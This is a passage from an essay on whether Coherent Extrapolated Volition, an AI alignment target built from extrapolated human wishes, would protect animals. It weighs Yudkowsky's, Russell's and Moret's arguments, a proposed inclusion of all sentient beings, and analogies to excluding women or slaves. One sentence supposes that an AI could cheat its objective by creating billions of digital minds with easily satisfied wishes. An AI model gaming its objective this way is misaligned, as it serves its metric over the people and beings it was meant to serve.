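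Yudkowsky argues that complex adaptations have to be nearly universal in any species that reproduces sexually. If an adaptation requires six genes, and each is present in 10% of the population, the chance that someone has all six is one in a million. Hardly anyone would get the benefit, so natural selection would barely favor the genes. A gene that depends on another gains little advantage until the other is common, so complex adaptations have to accumulate one gene at a time, each becoming nearly universal before the next can build on it. Apart from differences between the sexes, Yudkowsky expects all people to share the same basic emotional machinery. Tooby and Cosmides had earlier argued, in *On Universality and Uniqueness* (1990), that evolution explains both this shared human nature and the genetic differences between individuals.

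Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay replied that some genes are useful only while they are rare. Neither such a gene nor its rival takes over, so a population can keep both. Humanity might likewise contain a lasting mixture of people who are wary of outsiders and people who are generous to them. Group loyalty could still be universal, but people could differ greatly in how strongly they felt it.

People can also share an evolved mechanism without sharing the same wishes. If Buchanan and Powell are right that hostility to outsiders develops in response to threats, people from safe places and people from dangerous ones could want very different things.

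The claim that cultural preferences would cancel is even weaker. When a commenter asked whether the argument about genes also applied to ideas, someone, apparently Yudkowsky, answered that it didn't. But that only means learned ideas don't have to be universal. Some still are, and putting humans first could be one of them, since nearly every society has used animals.

Here is an invented world of three equally large societies, each with a favorite animal. The numbers show how much an animal's pain counts if the same pain in a human counts as 100.

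| | Dog | Cow | Pig |
|---|---|---|---|
| First society | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Second society | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Third society | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Average | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The average ranks the three animals equally and humans far above them. Averaging is only a crude substitute for CEV, but a stricter rule, under which the AI acts only where all three societies agree, would also keep the priority for humans and drop the preferences among animals. The result would be the same even if everyone in the table had learned their whole ranking from a schoolteacher. Whether a preference survives depends on how much it varies between people, and its origin is only a rough guide to that.

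A group bias against animals also differs from Yudkowsky's examples of hatred. Israeli and Palestinian hatreds cancel because both groups are in the extrapolation base, but animals are not in it. If humans are biased in favor of humans, and pigs would favor pigs, only the human bias counts. Excluding animals could therefore give species discounting an influence that no hatred between human groups would have.

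Still, a bias would have to survive the corrections before it could accumulate across people. If nobody would keep a preference after learning more, it wouldn't matter that everyone once shared it.

### Would people care enough?

Yudkowsky found speculation about CEV's results so distracting that he required members of his mailing list to donate $10 to his institute for 48 hours of arguing about the subject. People have speculated anyway, and some of them expect animals to do well under it.

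As Moret reports, Yudkowsky later suggested that if animals' interests ought to count, extrapolated humans would want them to count, so the AI would respect those interests without special instruction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues similarly in *Human Compatible* (2019) that people already care about animals to some extent, and that a machine that served their preferences with more foresight than they have might protect animals well enough. He also finds it hard to see why people should build a machine that gives animals' interests more weight than they do.

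Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation by Yudkowsky, adds a reason for optimism. Most people would gain very little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide whatever they needed, so even a small minority that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. Suppose 95 people out of 100 want something that harms animals, each with a strength of 1, and the other five oppose it, each with a strength of 30. The opposition totals 5 × 30 = 150, against 95 in favor. If the five cared half as much, they would lose by 75 to 95.

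This is a good argument about farming. A person who gives a pig's pain a hundredth of the weight of a human's would still have a reason to spare the pig if a substitute for pork were just as good and as cheap. Much of the harm from species discounting depends on a conflict between what people want and what animals need, and a very capable AI could remove many of these conflicts.

But giving extra weight to strong wishes protects animals only if those wishes are kind. Arbital includes a warning from Thomas Cederborg about one way of bargaining between people's values, in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Suppose 99% of people would create a paradise, worth 1 to each of them, while 1% would create a hell for everyone else, worth −100. The expected value of failed negotiations for each person in the majority is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would be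 better off accepting a deal that gave them nothing, so the cruel 1% could demand nearly everything. Yudkowsky agrees that this is enough reason to reject that version of bargaining.

Disagreement also creates a problem for animals. In Arbital's example, people all want to stay alive but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should protect their lives and leave the toppings alone. That rule is sensible for pizza, but if people couldn't agree about pigs, an AI that followed it would leave the pigs as their owners' property.

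### Moret's comparison with a CEV of men

Moret asks readers to imagine an AI that extrapolated only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it. Hardly anyone would be reassured by the possibility that the men might decide, after enough reflection, that women's interests matter as much as their own. If the men turned out not to care enough, women would suffer, and the designers could have avoided that risk by including them. Moret thinks the same reasoning counts against leaving out animals.

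Moret also thinks animals have more to fear from exclusion than women would. People tend to care most about those who are close or similar to them, and other humans are closer to them than animals are. People also have a worse record with animals. Moret asks us to imagine a world in which men already kept women as people keep farm animals, and killed nearly all of them before adulthood. Anyone in that world would trust a CEV of men even less. He takes factory farming as evidence about how far to trust a CEV of humans.

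Humans' past treatment of animals may make the danger look greater than it is, because CEV is supposed to correct the ignorance and self-deception that help factory farming continue. But it isn't enough to say that extrapolated humans would probably give animals their due. Anyone who relies on that should explain why they wouldn't trust extrapolated men to do the same for women.

Moret worries less about farming than about people with a superintelligence settling other planets and taking wildlife with them, by accident or because they love nature. Most wild animals may have lives with more suffering than pleasure, and cheap meat substitutes wouldn't prevent that suffering because the animals breed and starve without human involvement. Moret has similar fears about digital minds, which an AI might create in vast numbers and which might be able to suffer.

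### Extrapolating the squirrels

Moret's alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, would extrapolate the wishes of every sentient being. He would include anything with a real chance of being sentient, because uncertainty about whether a creature can suffer doesn't justify ignoring the risk. The AI would build a detailed model of each squirrel's mind, for example, and work out what the squirrel would want if it knew more and could think about it, without making the actual squirrel cleverer.

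It isn't obvious that this question has an answer. Don Loeb's worry about better-informed selves is much more serious for a squirrel, since a squirrel that could weigh moral arguments would have very little in common with a real one. Moret accepts that its preferences might be weird. He replies that ordinary humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, and that every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. The second reply is better, but it hardly requires extrapolation. We can know that a hen with a broken leg wants the pain to stop, and count her interests, without asking what she would want if she could reason about morality. Yudkowsky would presumably object that the programmers were then writing their own moral principles into the AI.

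Another objection is that predators would bring violent wishes into the calculation. Moret answers that their prey would be included too, and that the wish to escape terrible suffering is probably the strongest that any animal has. He can't rule out a bad result, but he considers it much less likely than neglect by humans.

The number of animals may be a bigger difficulty. There are roughly 20 quadrillion ants, or about 2.5 million for each person. If an ant's wishes counted a millionth as much as a human's, ants would outweigh humanity by 2.5 to 1. A designer could set the weight given to ants by multiplying the chance that they are sentient by how strong their interests would be if they were, but small changes in either guess would decide whether the AI worked mainly for people or for ants.

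The AI could also cheat by creating billions of digital minds with wishes that are easy to satisfy. To prevent this, Moret proposes consulting only the beings that exist before each action, and adding new ones once they exist. The extrapolated wishes of existing beings would then determine which new ones the AI created.

Some critics find the proposal undemocratic, since most people wouldn't vote for it. Moret replies that the critics are counting only human votes, although the AI would affect animals too. If people had drawn up the extrapolation base a few centuries ago, they would have left out many powerless humans, and they would have done better to consider the moral reasons than to follow popular opinion. Yudkowsky thinks that a designer who includes animals unfairly sides with the people who care about them, but leaving animals out also sides with the people who don't. His practical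 argument is better, because humans, unlike squirrels, can fight over an AI or refuse to cooperate with its builders.

Yudkowsky also points out that a base of living humans is simpler. Moret answers that a base of one person would be simpler still, and nobody thinks that makes it better. Moret is less persuasive when he argues that exclusion must matter because Yudkowsky insists on it, since Yudkowsky could consistently expect humans to protect animals and still fear what a squirrel's extrapolated mind might want.

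Moret assumes that sentient beings matter morally, so his argument gives someone who denies this no reason to include animals. He addresses people who think animals matter and expect a human CEV to protect them. He does not recommend carrying out his proposal. An AI built to value all sentient beings might create huge numbers of them and then misjudge their suffering, which would be worse than never creating them. Pushing for the proposal against strong opposition might also provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off.

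### The slave owner's volition

People discussing CEV online have disputed what it would do with the wishes of nineteenth-century slave owners in the American South. One participant expected the extrapolated owners to value Black and white people about equally. Otherwise, he argued, either the facts would have to justify racism, or the owners' basic standards of reasoning would have to be radically different from ours. Another asked what would happen if an owner valued white people more as an end in itself, rather than because of a mistaken belief, since learning new facts might then not change his racism. A third thought the owners would probably give up slavery, because their arguments for it were poor, but wouldn't have been astonished if they kept it. On this view, extrapolation can resolve contradictions in people's values, but the result depends on the values they start with.

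If the first participant is right, reflection would weaken species discounting to the extent that it rests on mistakes or conflicts with people's other values. But his argument overlooks the possibility, which Sharon Street's view allows, that a person could know all the facts, reason flawlessly and still care more about one group than another. If the owner could keep his racism that way, people could also keep their preference for humans. The third answer is the most plausible, and it makes the outcome for animals hard to predict, because people start with both sympathy for animals and loyalty to humans.

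The optimist also pointed out how quickly American society turned against the ideas that supported slavery. But slavery in the South ended through a war, and many former owners died without changing their minds. Their grandchildren grew up under different laws and heard different arguments. This shows that a society can change its values, but not that the original owners would have changed theirs if they had thought longer.

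Enslaved people also helped bring about the change themselves. Frederick Douglass escaped from slavery and then told audiences what it was like, which made it harder for them to believe that he was naturally suited to it. A CEV of everyone alive in 1850 would have included Douglass, and the owners would have had to "grow up together" with him. A human CEV excludes pigs, just as a CEV of the owners alone would have excluded Douglass. Pigs also can't tell people what their lives are like, and only people who already care about them will speak on their behalf.

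### If reflective people still disagree

Recent work gives some reason to doubt that reflection would lead everyone to agree. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), written for the research organization Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill think it unlikely that most people would eventually arrive at the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it. They are more hopeful that some people would, and that those people could then trade with others who wanted different things. Like Cederborg, they worry about threats, since someone who can credibly threaten what others care about most may gain more that way than by trading.

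Agreement about animals could easily be shallow. Today an animal rights activist and a conservationist may both want to close a factory farm that pollutes a river. But if they had a superintelligence and a few empty planets, the conservationist might want to fill the planets with forests, wolves and deer, while the activist might prefer to leave them empty because the deer would suffer. Both could be well informed, consistent, and more concerned about animals than most people are now.

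The conservationist and the activist might still reach a deal, especially if they cared about different things. The conservationist could accept a planet of forests without any animals that feel pain, and the activist could give up her claim to some other planet in return. How much suffering the deal prevented would depend on how much the activist was willing to give up and how many people like her were in the extrapolation base.
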